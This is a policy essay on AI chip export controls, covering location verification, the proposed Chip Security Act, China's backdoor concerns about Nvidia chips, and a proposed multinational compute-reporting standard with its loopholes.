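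An expiry date makes officials justify a control again, which gives affected states a regular chance to object. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Because 18 months is a minimum, it offers less reassurance than a firm end date might. But a developer with a dangerous project could wait for a control with a firm end date to expire.

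Finally, a government could promise never to trade safety controls for tariff cuts or a share of sales. Critics of the H200 deal come close to asking for this. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, which would make such deals harder without forbidding them. A sensible ban would still let a government relax a control in return for inspections. The ban would not make controls slower or less secret, but it would take away a bargaining tool, and it would be hard to enforce because two governments could settle chips and tariffs in the same week and deny any connection.

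### How a chip can show where it is

Sellers who can check a chip's location have less reason to refuse whole countries for fear of smuggling. In the usual method, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back, and the server times the round trip.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km. Even Hainan, an island off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. The 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, provided nobody has copied the chip's key. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip.

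The engineer Tim Fist expects this method to identify the country a chip is in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would reveal a chip's move from Malaysia to Shanghai, but it might not distinguish Singapore from Johor, just across the water.

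The American chip industry's trade association called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. The basic method is probably feasible, but nobody has shown how well it resists determined smugglers.

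A location check would help against smuggling, but it doesn't reveal who is renting the chip or what they are doing with it. A company could train a dangerous model in an approved data centre and pass every check.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require some such check on AI chips sent abroad for data centres. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version in June for the annual defence bill. Commerce would have 210 days to recommend methods, 270 to propose rules and a year to put them into force. It could choose among four kinds of check:

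- periodic audits at the site;
- periodic statements, from an American company or another that Commerce trusts, that every chip is accounted for;
- timed signals like those described above;
- any other method that gives strong evidence that a chip has not gone to an embargoed country.

Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip.

The proposed Chip Security Act would cover exports to friends and rivals alike, but the Commerce Department could vary the checks by region and by company. An American operator in Malaysia might only have to sign statements while a Malaysian competitor had to admit inspectors. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. Commerce could waive the checks if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, which is a commercial reason to drop a safety measure. Brian Mast, who chairs the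 House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill was about "winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

The most promising clause for foreign buyers directs Commerce to consider recommending looser export rules for chips that carry the checks, but the bill doesn't oblige it to recommend anything. If Commerce used the clause generously, a Thai company might get chips it otherwise couldn't.

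Mast's committee approved the bill in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The chip bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump would have to sign this one with almost anything in it.

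Without waiting for the law, Nvidia told "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States on 30 November that they must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location from server data and message delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia did not demand the same of American neoclouds, so its requirement has the same flaw that Singapore might object to in the November rule.

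### Why China summoned Nvidia

China objected to tracking long before any law required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways to spy on or control a device) in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and American experts' remarks that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches.

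The suspicion had some basis. In May 2025 Foster had told Reuters he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting up. The Chip Security Act contains only the tracking, but Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft of the act prohibited features that disabled chips without due process. The weaker June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid one.

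China may also have wanted to steer companies towards Huawei, since the summons came about two weeks after Washington agreed to license the H20 again. If so, the regulator had good reason to warn of a backdoor whether or not it believed there was one.

### What could a distrustful buyer check?

No buyer can prove that a chip with some 80 billion transistors has no hidden function, but buyers can reduce the number of places where one could be hidden.

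The location software is the easiest part to check. Nvidia could publish the source code, and the buyer could compile it and confirm that the result exactly matches the program on the chip. The buyer would also need to approve every update, or Nvidia could pass the inspection and a day later replace the program with one the buyer would have rejected.

The buyer could then route all the chip's messages through its own gateway, which would let out only short location replies in a fixed format. Even these replies might carry secrets. In the late 1970s, while studying sensors that would let the Soviet Union count American missiles, the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons realised that someone could hide extra information in the part of a message that proves it is genuine. A signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message closes that channel. The chip could still signal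 by replying slightly early or late. The gateway could not smooth out the timing without spoiling the location check, but it could limit the leak by allowing only a few checks a day.

Hardware is much harder to check. Suppose the seller had tampered with 5% of the chips in a shipment. If the buyer's engineers took apart 60 chips picked at random, they would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), though they would still have to recognise the tampering. Sampling does not help if a backdoor is part of the design, because then every chip has it. The engineers would need to compare the chips with Nvidia's design files, and Nvidia would not want to give its most valuable secrets to China. If the two governments could find a laboratory they both trusted, it could hold the files.

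The buyer could test for a kill switch by disconnecting some chips from the outside world for a few months and checking whether they kept working. This would expose a chip that stops without permission. A chip that shuts down on a secret command would pass the test, but the command would have to get through the buyer's gateway.

The buyer would also care who runs the location servers. Faisal reports that Fleet Intelligence can track chips for US government audits. If a Singaporean agency ran the servers instead and told Washington only about chips that failed a check, American officials would learn much less about honest customers. These precautions might well satisfy a Malaysian bank, but the Chinese army would reasonably want more.

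### A cloud standard run by several states

Joint customer checks could cover what location checks miss. Suppose the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Malaysia and India agreed on one standard for their cloud providers. Each provider would verify who ultimately owned each customer. Without needing to look at the customer's code, it would also calculate the most computing the customer could have done, by multiplying the billed hours of chip time by the chips' top speed. It would report any customer above 10²⁴ operations in 90 days to its national regulator.

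The shared threshold for action would be 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, added up across all providers. About 1,300 H200s running continuously could reach it. Companies that train on their own chips would have to report themselves as customers, so the standard would apply to OpenAI as well as to an Indian start-up.

The regulators would send the totals to a shared office, replacing each customer's name with a code. Each owner would have the same code at every provider in every country, so the office could add up the totals without knowing whose they were. The regulators would generate the codes with a secret key, so that the office could not identify customers by trying every company in a business register.

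| Who | What they see | What they do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Owners and hours of chip time | Code, data and model weights |
| Provider's national regulator | Names and totals of large customers in its own country | Names of customers elsewhere |
| Shared office | A code and a total for each large customer | Names, until a total passes the threshold |
| Customer's home government | Its own company's name and answers | Other countries' companies |
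| Other members | National totals, and the file on any case that goes to a vote | Routine customers |

A laboratory in India might rent 600 H200s in Singapore, 500 in Malaysia and 400 in Ireland. Over 90 days, each provider would report between 3×10²⁴ and 5×10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, but the shared office would add these up to 1.15×10²⁵. The total would pass the threshold only on about the 78th day, when the training run was nearly over, so customers would have to declare large bookings in advance.

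Once a booking passed the threshold, the office would learn the laboratory's name, and the Indian regulator would have 14 days to find out what the model was for, how the laboratory would test it and how it would protect the weights. Testers from two other members would examine the finished model before its release. If the laboratory refused, or the tests found a serious danger, four of the six members could vote to suspend its access for 30 days. They would publish their reasons, and the laboratory could appeal to an independent panel. India would have the same rights over American laboratories, whereas the 2024 American proposal would have sent the reports only to Washington.

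The design follows Al Ramiah and colleagues in having different bodies set the rules, enforce them and check compliance. The members would set the threshold together, national regulators would enforce it, and the shared office would check the providers. To do this, the office could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, a proposal Belfield describes. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The office would learn only whether the chip was in use.

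The standard would do well on all five features if its members also agreed not to trade votes for tariffs, but it could still fail. If the Indian laboratory rented through three shell companies with no visible link, it would get three codes, and the computing recorded under each would be below the threshold. A customer could also use 11 or more providers and stay just under 10²⁴ with each, although splitting one training run among so many sites would slow it down. Criminals who only wanted to run a finished model would need too few chips to appear in any report. China's own data centres would go unreported unless China joined, and the other members would then need a way to check its reports.

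The greatest political weakness is that the United States would still control the chip supply. If Malaysia voted against Washington, the Commerce Department could delay the country's next chip licence. Malaysia would have little reason to vote freely unless the United States also gave up some control over licences, which is probably the hardest concession to get.

### A state that expects to lose

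Sceptics can reply that better design addresses the wrong problem, because it may convince a government that nobody is deceiving it without making the outcome acceptable. Suppose every country agreed to stop training models above a certain size just after an American company had trained one. The same limit would apply to everyone but would preserve the American lead, so China could refuse it even if it trusted every inspector.

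I find no way around this for a rival close behind the leader, at least through better drafting.

Such a rival would want compensation, perhaps in chips, or time to catch up before the limit took effect, and governments would have to negotiate either one separately. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) describe the push for new chip curbs as political leverage, and a fairer appeals process would be unlikely to change their minds.

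The objection is much weaker for countries that do not expect to lead in AI. Malaysia and Singapore would lose little from a limit on the largest training runs and have more to fear from a sudden loss of access. Clear conditions and a vote could matter a lot to them. Singapore's offer to help with American checks suggests that some governments will accept intrusive rules if doing so secures their supply of chips.

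### Too weak to prevent a catastrophe?

People who fear a catastrophe worry instead that a control everyone accepts may not stop anything. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the act's audits are "periodic", which gives smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, also make visits at random or at short notice. Rehman adds that the deadline for basic checks has slipped from 180 days to a year, and that improved checks might take about four years. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the text of the bill supports these points.

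The resources are also modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. The IAEA spends well over €100 million a year on nuclear inspections. The comparison is a little unfair because chip companies would do much of the tracking, but ten people could not investigate many suspicious data centres.

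The stronger a control is, the more buyers tend to fear it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely if they exceeded a limit. Such hardware might stop a dangerous training run that no inspector could reach in time, but it is also very close to what the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of building.

Several states could share control over whether chips keep running. For example, chips could need a new permit each month, signed by any three of five governments. Washington could not then shut down India's data centres on its own, because it would have to persuade two other governments to withhold their signatures. But Washington also could not act as quickly as it did against Fable 5 in June, since the chips would run until their current permit expired. Daily permits would allow faster action, but a network fault or a dispute among officials could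 then shut down a hospital's computers by the next morning.
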